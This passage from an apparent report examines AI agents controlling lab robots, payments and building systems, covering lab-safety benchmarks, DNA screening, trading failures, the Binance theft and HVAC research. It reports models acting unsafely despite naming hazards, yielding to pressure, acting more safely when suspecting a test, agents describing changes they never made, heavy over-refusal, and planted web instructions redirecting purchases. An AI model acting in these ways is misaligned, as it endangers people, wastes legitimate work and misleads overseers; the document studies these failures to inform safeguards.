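*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 tasks, using views from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. On multiple-choice questions about safety, people scored 92.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 76.4. When the models had to identify the hazards themselves, explain them and plan what to do, GPT-5.2's score fell to 53.7, while people scored 87.3. GPT-5.2 had also helped to write the tasks, which, if anything, should have favoured it. These models are now about a year old, but there is still a gap between recognising a right answer and producing one.

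*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested newer models and measured what they did as well as what they said. Alt built 11 tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a kitchen, each with a harmless-sounding instruction and a danger in the scene. One instruction was to put everything that needed to stay cold into the fridge, but one item was a bacterial culture and the fridge was for reagents. The models sometimes answered in a chat about an imaginary robot and sometimes controlled a simulated robot arm, and they had the same information about the danger in both cases.

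Across six models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm, and from 14% to 42% on the laboratory tasks alone. Three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, so a laboratory that tested it only in chat would have thought it one of the safest. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

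In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model's output mentioned the danger before the model acted. In one, DeepSeek's output noted that mixing two stock liquids would release a toxic gas, but still included a plan to mix them. The plan was to mention the gas in the final report, which would be too late to protect anyone standing at the bench.

Some models also gave in too easily. When a model refused, a scripted supervisor pressed it to proceed up to three times without giving new information about the danger. With the robot arm, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes, but gave way to the supervisor in another 54. Most models that gave way did so at the first reassurance. The two GPT models never gave way in 1,131 attempts. Alt suggests that a person who overrides a refusal should have to name the specific hazard, which would at least show that they understood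 it.

Refusing everything isn't a solution either. Ten of the tasks had another version in which the scene included a safe way to do the job. The table gives the results when the model controlled the robot.

| Model | Acted unsafely | Finished the job safely | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
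| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

Where a mistake could injure someone, the GPT models' excessive caution is much better than being too willing to comply. But an assistant that declines five jobs out of six will tempt its users to switch to one that refuses less often.

All of this happened in a simulator with one kind of robot, and 11 tasks are too few to rank the models reliably. Unsafe actions might well be more frequent outside tests, since the three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion of a test.

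If a model identifies a danger and proceeds anyway, giving it more information about chemistry won't help much, but checking each robot command might. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written safety rules into automatic checks that run while the robot works, starting from 203 rules on topics such as incompatible materials, quantities, equipment and waste. *Safe-SDL* (2026) argues for the same approach on the grounds that models still fail safety tests too often to be the only safeguard.

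### Watching every step and missing the purpose

Checks of this kind are good at catching a dangerous mixture but much worse at catching a series of individually safe steps that together produce something dangerous.

The main difficulty in overseeing an automated laboratory is knowing what its steps are for. Software orders every step and can record it, so absent or faulty sensors are less of a concern than in an industrial plant, where they often cause operators to miss problems. But a robot that dispenses a clear liquid, seals a plate and warms it for 20 hours makes the same movements whether the product is harmless or not. A person watching through a camera would learn almost nothing about the product, and a log of every movement might not help much more.

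A reviewer has to look at the whole experiment and the materials that went into it. A hackathon prototype by Gault takes this approach. A digital protocol already contains enough structure to trace where each material came from and where it went, so software can check the whole workflow against a laboratory's rules and list any rules the workflow triggers. A language model can add comments but can't override the fixed rules without leaving a record.

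Rules can describe only hazards that somebody already understands. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that checking content is poorly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. If they are right, even an expert with the complete protocol may be unable to tell whether the product is dangerous, though the expert could still ask why the customer wants it.

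An agent's own explanation is useful, but it isn't enough to establish what the agent did. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 wrote notebook entries that set out its reasoning, and the staff fixed the stock solutions because it reported early on how much the results varied. But the agents in Joo and Kim's trial described changes they had never made. A reviewer should therefore compare the notebook with the instrument records and the orders for materials.

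### Can people keep up?

Experiments are slow, so human review adds relatively little delay. Most of the Ginkgo reactions took 20 hours, so an hour's review would have made each cycle only about 5% longer. If a person reviews an experiment before it starts, they also do so before any of the clocks in the rescue condition begin to run.

But a laboratory can run many slow experiments at once. Ginkgo's last three rounds took two months and covered 15,264 mixtures on 238 plates. A reviewer who spent one minute on each mixture would have needed about 254 hours, or 29 hours a week. Few people could do that attentively for long. Reviewing whole plates instead, at ten minutes each, would have taken under five hours a week.

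A person can therefore review whole plates, as long as software has already checked each mixture against fixed limits. The reviewer can then concentrate on what is new, such as an ingredient the laboratory hasn't used before or a product somebody wants to ship. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 couldn't use a new ingredient until a person had bought it, and the purchase was a natural point to ask what the ingredient was for.

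Approving an experiment offers little protection if the agent can change it afterwards. Cloud laboratories often let customers adjust a run in progress, so software should either lock the approved protocol or require new approval for any change beyond set limits.

Approval also can't stop an accident in the middle of a run. Two liquids can react in seconds, even in an experiment planned to take hours. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that many of these laboratories work day and night. The person responsible may therefore be at home. Brockmann and colleagues add that a remote customer can't check an experiment as often, or catch mistakes as early, as somebody standing next to it. So even a laboratory that reviews every protocol needs automatic shutdowns and ventilation for local accidents, much as a plant does.

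### Checking customers and orders

Many biological experiments begin with an order for synthetic DNA, so the supplier has a chance to intervene before the laboratory starts work. According to the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a supplier compares the ordered sequence with a public database, and its experts review the order if the closest match belongs to a harmful pathogen. US guidance from 2010 recommended also checking the customer and following up on anything suspicious.

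Nucleic acid screening in the United States developed piecemeal, through a series of reactions by companies and the federal government since 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) describes screening as one of several imperfect safeguards, which reduce the risk when suppliers adopt them widely and consistently. Each supplier sees only its own orders and may miss a suspicious pattern spread across several suppliers, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that they share information.

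Cloud laboratories have less guidance to follow. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, warns that current biosecurity policy doesn't address the combination of capable models and remote laboratories. A customer can design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another. The roadmap points to proposals for an industry security consortium, like the one DNA suppliers have, and for "know your customer" checks, in which providers verify customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Feldman and colleagues propose that research institutions vouch for their own scientists.

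Reports differ on how strict cloud laboratories are today. Brockmann and colleagues think that their limited screening might not deter a determined customer who could hide their identity and intentions. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a new customer has to talk through the protocol with the provider's staff, who will ask what it is for. Both could be right. A long conversation with each customer is a good check, but it works only while there are few customers, and a skilled liar might pass it.

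Customer checks confirm that a university or company is genuine, but they don't reveal when an honest customer's agent is placing an order because of a planted instruction. Screening the order itself still works, because it doesn't depend on who placed the order or why. A laboratory can also require a named person to approve any material that its agent hasn't ordered before.

### What still limits an agent?

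Some biologists think worries about automated laboratories far exceed what the machines can do now. According to the forum post, outside scientists can use only a handful of cloud laboratories. A 2025 study by the research institute RAND found 15 organisations worldwide, but the post says most serve only their owners. Contracts at one leading provider reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software, and its engineers have to help adapt every new protocol, so the effort is worthwhile mainly for customers who want to run the same procedure many times.

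Robots can also fail at a task even when the model directing them makes the right choice. *Labference* (2026) tested a GPT-driven robot on a weighing task in which it had to read a scale and add the right weight. It chose correctly in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped things, and its reasoning was slow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the Ginkgo work needed experienced people to improve the protocols and handle the reagents.

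Anyone who wanted to cause mass harm would face further obstacles, including cost and the need for critical materials and practical know-how, according to Brockmann and colleagues. They consider it highly unlikely that a cloud laboratory could make large quantities of a weapon unnoticed, and they expect any misuse to be confined to development and testing.

These are good reasons to doubt that an agent could make something dangerous on its own today, starting with only an internet connection. They apply less to an agent that already works in a well-equipped laboratory, with materials in stock, trusted accounts and staff who load whatever is scheduled. The need for expertise is also shrinking. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could begin to operate specialised biological design software, which could lower the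 barrier for people without training. Their tests covered only the first steps, so they don't show that an agent could finish a working design.

Some of today's protection is a side effect of incomplete automation. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the reagents because the machines couldn't, so a trained person handled everything that went in. A laboratory that automated the loading would lose that check unless it added another.

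## Which financial transactions can an agent make that nobody can undo?

If an agent makes a fraudulent purchase with a credit card, its owner usually has months to dispute the payment, but only a few seconds if the agent sends the same sum by instant bank transfer. This is because each payment system has its own rules for when settlement becomes final and whether anyone can reverse a transaction afterwards.

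Payments that can't be reversed protect the recipient. A car dealer who hands over the keys needs to know that the buyer can't cancel the payment that evening. Banks need the same certainty, and since 1998 EU law has protected settled payments even when the bank that sent them goes bankrupt. Making every payment reversible would help the owners of careless agents, but recipients could no longer count on keeping the money.

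| Transaction | When it becomes binding | Who can reverse it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The bank approves it in seconds and pays the merchant within days | The cardholder's bank, usually for up to 120 days |
| Instant bank payment | Within about 10 seconds | Nobody, though the recipient may return the money or a court may order it |
| Share trade | Within a fraction of a second | The exchange, if the price was clearly wrong |
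| Bitcoin transfer | After about an hour, by convention | Nobody, though whoever controls the receiving wallet may return the money |

### Cards and bank payments

Card payments are the easiest of the four to reverse. In a *chargeback*, the cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. That bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which then takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence, and if the banks can't agree, the card network decides. Someone who reads their statement once a month will usually catch a fraudulent purchase in time to dispute it.

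But chargebacks cover only certain problems, such as fraud, goods that never arrive and goods that don't match their description. If an agent orders 40 chairs instead of four, none of these has happened, so the owner depends on the shop's returns policy. The owner may also struggle to claim that the purchase was unauthorised. US rules on debit cards and bank transfers generally don't protect customers from a person they gave account access to, and those rules were written without software agents in mind.

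Instant payments are much harder to correct. The US Federal Reserve's FedNow service settles payments within seconds at any hour, and in the euro area an instant payment must arrive within 10 seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may already have spent it. A person who needs two minutes to notice a payment and react can't stop it, so any human check has to come before the agent sends it.

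Regulators have added checks before the payment and compensation after it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to tell customers, before sending a transfer, whether the recipient's name matches the account number. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they suspect fraud, and since October 2024 they have had to refund most victims of fraudulent transfers, up to £85,000. The banks fund these refunds, so the fraudster may still have the money. The refunds don't cover mistakes such as paying the wrong person.

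Recovering a mistaken payment can take years even when the sender is a large bank. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and a trial court ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022.

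### Shares and cryptocurrency

When an exchange matches a buyer with a seller, both are immediately bound to the trade. In the United States, the shares and money change hands on the next business day, but neither side can back out on its own in the meantime. A firm can ask the exchange to cancel a trade, generally within 30 minutes, but only if the price was far from the market price. If an agent mistakenly buys a million shares at the market price, the trade stands, and the agent's owner has to sell the shares at whatever price buyers will pay.

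Cryptocurrency transfers don't go through a bank or exchange. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared ledger, the blockchain, and they accept a transfer if it carries a valid digital signature from the sender's wallet. Bitcoin's computers add a block of transfers to its ledger about every ten minutes. Each later block makes a transfer harder to reverse, so cautious recipients wait for six blocks. After that, nobody has the authority to cancel the transfer, even if everyone agrees it was a theft.

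The exception is some digital tokens, which the companies that issue them can freeze. Freezing stops the holder from spending the tokens but doesn't by itself return them to the owner. Bitcoin has no issuer, so no company can freeze it this way. According to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026), thieves who robbed the exchange Binance in October 2026 converted about $175 million of what they took into bitcoin.

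### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

For about two decades, software has traded faster than people can follow, so trading is the best record of how automation fails at that speed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the day in a joint report.

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 share index |
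| 14:41 to 14:45 | The price of the futures falls by more than 5% |
| 14:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures start to recover |
| 14:47 | The Dow Jones share index reaches its low, about 9% below the previous day's close |
| 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Each minute, the fund company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This normally keeps a large sale from swamping the market. But high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Volume rose although few people wanted to buy, so the program sold faster. It finished in about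 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

People still dispute how much this sale mattered. The exchange's owner argued that it was too small a share of trading to have caused the crash, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. If that is right, monitoring each program for unusual behaviour would have given little warning.

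During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, many trades took place at absurd prices, some as low as a cent or as high as $100,000 a share. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40. Trades below that threshold stood, so an investor who had sold at 55% below the 14:40 price could not reverse the sale.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software update, according to the SEC's order against the company.

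| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| Last days of July | A technician installs new trading software on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth |
| 08:01 | Knight's systems start sending staff automatic emails about an error, 97 of them before the market opens |
| 09:30 | The market opens, and old code on the eighth server starts sending orders repeatedly |
| After 09:30 | Staff remove the new software from the seven good servers, which start making the same mistake |
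| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

The old code was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that kept count. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Investors rescued the company with $400 million within a week, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

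Knight's staff received the first email 89 minutes before the market opened, but nobody had designed the emails as alarms and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the company lost about $10 million a minute, and the staff's attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Cutting the system's connection to the exchanges would have stopped its orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault first. A firm that lets an agent trade needs a switch that cuts this connection, and someone who may use it without asking permission.

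### Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits

A *circuit breaker* pauses trading after a large price movement, giving people time to decide whether the new price makes sense. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges stop trading all shares for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. In 2010 the lowest threshold was 10%, so the Flash Crash didn't reach it.

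After the crash, regulators added limits for individual shares. For most of the day, large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

Circuit breakers act after the market has moved, but *pre-trade limits* stop an order before it reaches the market, so there is no trade to reverse. Under the SEC's *market access rule*, adopted in November 2010, a broker must automatically reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker has to control these checks itself, even when orders come directly from a customer's computer, so a customer's trading agent can't switch them off.

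The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the system that sent the orders. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed the limit in under a second. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

### Have these controls helped?

The most direct evidence comes from an error at Citigroup in May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits that nobody could override blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup's system had also produced 711 warnings, but the pop-up window showed only the first few, and the trader dismissed it. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million because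 it had too few limits of the kind that blocked the $255 billion.

The evidence for circuit breakers is more mixed. The futures price stopped falling after the five-second pause in 2010, but we can't tell from a single event whether it would have kept falling without the pause. Trading halted across the market four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended. But on 24 August 2015, almost 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder to work out what some of the funds were worth.

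China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced trading halts at falls of 5% and 7%, which ended trading early on two of the first four days. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt locked them in, and regulators suspended the system the same week. A pause can speed up a crash if investors can see it coming. Agents that can calculate exactly how close the threshold is would increase that danger.

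### What agents may do with money now

Consumer agents can already buy things. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's competing agent, Muse, had over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by late October, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some of the agents in Anthropic's data also appeared to trade cryptocurrency. A credit card protects users far better than a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet does, but users probably think more about which agent to trust than about which account to connect.

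Companies have designed several protocols for these purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Users who are present sign the exact basket and price. If they will be away, they can sign conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for under $200, and the agent can buy when it finds a match. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe take a similar approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, which gives the merchant a payment token that only that merchant can use, up to a maximum amount.

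If an agent follows an instruction planted on a web page, a mandate can limit the loss to $200, as long as the merchant or bank checks it. The signed record should also help settle disputes about what the user asked for. But a mandate doesn't delay the point at which a payment becomes irreversible. This matters more with x402 payments, which have no chargebacks. x402 is a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets programs pay websites automatically in tokens tied to the dollar. Most of these payments are tiny, but an agent stuck in a loop could make 10,000 payments of five cents and lose $500, so it needs a limit on its total spending as well as on each payment.

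Central banks are still testing agents in simulations. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai had a ChatGPT model manage a simulated bank's payments during the day. Paying early may leave a bank without cash for something urgent, but waiting delays everyone who is expecting its money. Without special training, the model kept a reserve, put urgent payments first and otherwise paid promptly, much as a human cash manager would. The scenarios were simple and no money moved. They show that a model can balance these risks, but not how often it would make an expensive mistake over thousands of days or whether it would act on a fraudulent message marked "urgent".

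### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) describes it as possibly the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who his colleagues were, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, they tricked a second engineer into downloading malicious code during interviews for a fake job. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools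 to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to get into the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen a wallet's private key, the secret number used to sign its transactions. The attackers didn't need a key because the signing service accepted their requests. An agent with permission to use such a service could also move money without the key, so keeping the key secret from the agent isn't enough to keep the money safe.

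The first transfers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance received an alert and suspended withdrawals, but the thefts continued. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) explains that the attackers had given themselves permissions that bypassed the normal withdrawal system. Binance had to develop a procedure to revoke those permissions, which took longer because it had divided control of its wallets and no single key could cancel everything. The last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56 UTC, 3 hours and 51 minutes after the first.

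A limit on hourly withdrawals would have helped only if Binance had built it into the signing service, because every transfer had to pass through that service. The attackers took an average of about $27 million a minute, so even with a working alert, Binance would have lost an enormous amount by the time staff understood the alert.

### How much did the AI tool matter?

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance listed the compromised AI tool as one of several means of attack, alongside the fake interviews, malicious downloads and an advanced way of authorising transactions. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool and that the rest of the attack didn't require a model.

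Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by blaming AI for making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such thefts worse soon. Both may be right about hacking in general, but the public evidence about this theft supports Segal more than Zhao. Zhao also has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the exchange's own controls. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic traced the stolen money and found no sign that AI agents were deciding where to send it, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

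The tool still helped the attackers get from an engineer they had tricked to two engineers who worked on the wallets. Without it they might have found another way, as attackers did for years before companies had such tools. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that it had given users more access than they needed. The case is reasonable evidence that an internal agent can connect parts of a company that were meant to be separate, though it does little to show that an agent will steal by itself.

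### An exact record that comes too late

Financial systems keep better records than most physical systems. A tank's level gauge can stick, but a ledger records the exact sum, the time and the receiving account. On a blockchain, the public can see these records too. Within days, Elliptic had traced the stolen money through 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions.

By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half the total. On 22 November, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. Investigators could see this money but had not recovered it. The FBI seized more than $1.2 billion, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, so recovery is sometimes possible with a government's help.

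Monitorability requires that someone can see a problem in time to act. A rough fraud check that holds a payment for an hour can therefore be much more useful than a perfect record of a payment that is already final. The record also covers only the transaction itself. It shows that an agent paid a supplier $40,000, but not whether the invoice was real.

### What if many agents act at once?

Limiting how much each agent can transfer doesn't limit the total that many agents can move at once. Suppose a million people with $5,000 each tell their agents to move their savings if their bank seems unsafe. One alarming news story could lead the agents to withdraw $5 billion within minutes, in the middle of the night, even though every transfer is legitimate and within its limit.

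People can already do something similar with phones. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. After the Binance theft, customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). Binance survived, but one failure can lead to a second demand for money when the company has least to spare.

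Simple automation can also make many people sell at once. Cryptocurrency exchanges automatically sell the holdings of customers who borrowed to invest and whose losses grow too large. The sales lower the price, which forces more sales. This happened on a huge scale in October 2025. Bloomingbit's *Binance CEO cites 'mass liquidations in October'* (2026) reports that Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, later said the selling had hit every exchange. Teng was defending Binance against claims that it was to blame, but one would expect selling across all exchanges when they follow similar rules.

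Financial authorities worry that AI will make this more common. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that firms relying on the same few models and data sources might trade alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern in April 2025 and added that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to increase it.

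The experimental evidence is less alarming so far. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated a well-known trading experiment with language models. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues and copied other traders less than human professionals had. But each trader in the experiment had separate information, and many copies of one model reading the same news story might well reach the same conclusion independently.

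### Money can be repaid, but lives cannot

Lost money can be replaced, unlike the lives of the 15 people who died at Texas City. This is a strong reason to treat a payment mistake as less serious than an explosion, even when the payment is final and the sum is large. Binance, for example, promised to cover its customers' losses and, as Law360 reports, later announced that it had replaced all the stolen assets.

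Repayment needs someone who is willing and able to pay, though. Binance could find billions of dollars, but a family whose agent sends its house deposit to a stranger may find nobody to repay it. Compensation also doesn't take the money from whoever received it. UN investigators have reported that stolen cryptocurrency helps pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. If the FBI is right about who robbed Binance, repaying the customers did not prevent that harm.

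Losses that spread through the economy can also lead to deaths. *Economic suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America* (Reeves, McKee and Stuckler, 2014) estimated that there were at least 10,000 more suicides between 2008 and 2010 than expected from earlier trends. This estimate depends on what would have happened without the recession. No agent has caused anything close to a financial crisis, and an agent that can spend $200 on a credit card could not realistically cause one. A crisis is much harder to rule out with agents that manage a bank's payments, or with millions of agents that might all empty their owners' accounts on the same night.

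## Are building systems a safe place to start?

An ordinary office is generally a good place to try out AI agents because mistakes are often easy to undo. If an agent makes a room too warm, somebody can turn the cooling back up, whereas a bank transfer to the wrong account may be irreversible. But the software that runs the heating is often also connected to doors, lifts and fire protection, where a wrong command can trap or kill people.

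This software is part of the building management system (BMS), the operational technology that runs a building's equipment. It usually controls heating, cooling and ventilation directly, and often lighting. Lifts, electronic door locks and fire alarms tend to have their own controllers, which report to the BMS and sometimes accept commands from it. Smoke control combines several of these systems. In a fire, fans extract smoke or blow clean air into the stairwells, while dampers (movable flaps in the ducts) close to keep smoke out of other rooms.

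A point is a single reading or command in a building system, such as a room temperature or a valve position. A large building can have tens of thousands of points, according to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026). Manufacturers name points differently and often cryptically, so an agent with broad access could easily change the wrong one.

### Why room temperature is forgiving

When the cooling stops, heat from people and equipment has to warm the floor, walls and furniture as well as the air. Suppose an office of about 100 square metres holds ten people, who with their computers and lights give off 3 kilowatts of heat, or 3 kilojoules a second. If the room and its contents absorb 10,000 kilojoules for each degree they warm, one degree takes

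**10,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 3,300 seconds, or about 55 minutes**

If an agent turns off the cooling at 9:00, when the room is at 23 °C, the room will reach 27 °C shortly before 13:00. The air warms faster at first because it heats up before the concrete does, and strong sun would warm the room sooner. But the people in the room will probably complain long before the heat harms them, and turning the cooling back on fixes the mistake. The test chamber in Joo and Kim's trial was similarly slow to respond.

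This reasoning depends on the occupants being healthy and able to complain or leave. In a care home during a heatwave, a few extra degrees for several days can kill frail residents.

### Where the same fault is urgent

A data hall, the room in a data centre that holds the servers, heats up far faster than an office. In *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, Lin, Zhang and VanGilder simulated a hall about the same size as the office above but with 400 kilowatts of equipment, which gives off more than 130 times as much heat. The average temperature rose by about 6 °C in the first minute after the cooling stopped, and the whole hall was too hot after about five minutes.

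The server racks in that simulation used at most 6 kilowatts each. In a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, 24% of operators had racks that used at least 30 kilowatts, up from 19% a year earlier. TechTarget warns that staff in the densest halls may have less than a minute to act.

Restarting the cooling may also take too long. In another example, Lin and colleagues assume that a chiller, the machine that cools the water, needs 12 minutes to restart. If the hall overheats in five minutes, even an operator who notices the mistake immediately can't restart the chiller in time. Cold water already in the pipes can keep cooling the hall until the chiller is back, but only if the pumps and fans keep running. Servers usually shut themselves down before the heat destroys them, so the main loss is the services they were providing.

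In an operating theatre, ventilation matters more than temperature. It typically replaces the air about 20 times an hour and keeps the pressure slightly higher than in the corridor, so that unfiltered air doesn't flow in. If an agent slows the fans to save energy, this protection can fail within minutes, and staff may not connect the change with an infection that appears a week later. A room for tuberculosis patients needs a lower pressure than the corridor, so applying either room's pressure setting to the other would endanger people.

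In a pharmaceutical store, a brief mistake can ruin the stock. Many vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C, and some lose their potency if they freeze. Correcting a setpoint of −4 °C that should have been 4 °C does not restore vaccines that have already frozen. They may also look normal, in which case staff could detect the damage only by checking the temperature log.

A BMS may present all these rooms in the same format, so engineers have to set an agent's permitted range for each room rather than approve "temperature control" for the whole building.

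### What have researchers let models control?

In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They searched the academic database Scopus for work published between January 2023 and March 2026 and found 142 records. They kept 66 studies that had tested a model on a relevant task and sorted them into four levels of responsibility.

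| Level | What the model does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommends an action | Decides and acts |
| Generates for review | Writes code, a report or a set of parameters | Reviews it before use |
| Autonomous, low risk | Issues commands where little is at stake, such as comfort setpoints | Gives no prior approval |
| Autonomous, high risk | Issues commands that affect safety, such as emergency ventilation | Gives no prior approval |

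None of the 66 studies gave a model autonomous high-risk control. Four gave a model autonomous low-risk control, but not in a live building. Nearly half of the 66 were about simulating a building's energy use rather than operating its equipment.

The best evidence from a real building comes from an office where a model chose the heating and cooling settings for about seven and a half weeks, using sensor readings, heat maps and occupants' feedback. The reported energy saving was 47.9%, but this result comes from a single research programme, and savings depend heavily on how wasteful the earlier settings were. In a simulation of a hospital's chillers, a model saved only 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy.

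Neubauer and colleagues considered none of the systems ready for general use. They attributed the absence of high-risk control to researchers' restraint, which is sensible but means the review contains no evidence about how safely a model would handle emergency ventilation. Only one reviewer classified the studies. The search excluded preprints and vendors' demonstrations, so the review can't show what companies have already installed.

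The review also identifies a problem with judging models by their accuracy. In one study, a model named almost every equipment fault correctly but sometimes gave the wrong cause. A technician who trusted the explanation might replace a working part. Neubauer and colleagues recommend that a person review anything that affects safety. They also recommend that engineers set fixed limits outside the model, keep a fallback controller that works without it, log its inputs and outputs, and test it on data from real buildings.

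### From Google's cooling system to today's products

AI was controlling the cooling in data centres years before anyone built agents from language models. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the companies then let the system apply the settings itself, because operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would use the least energy within its safety limits.

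The system had eight safeguards:

- It discarded actions when it had low confidence in them.
- It checked the remaining actions against the operators' limits, and the local controls checked them again.
- It monitored continuously for violations of those limits.
- The cloud software and the data centre stayed in constant communication.
- If the system violated a limit, it switched automatically to a neutral state.
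- Such switches were gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
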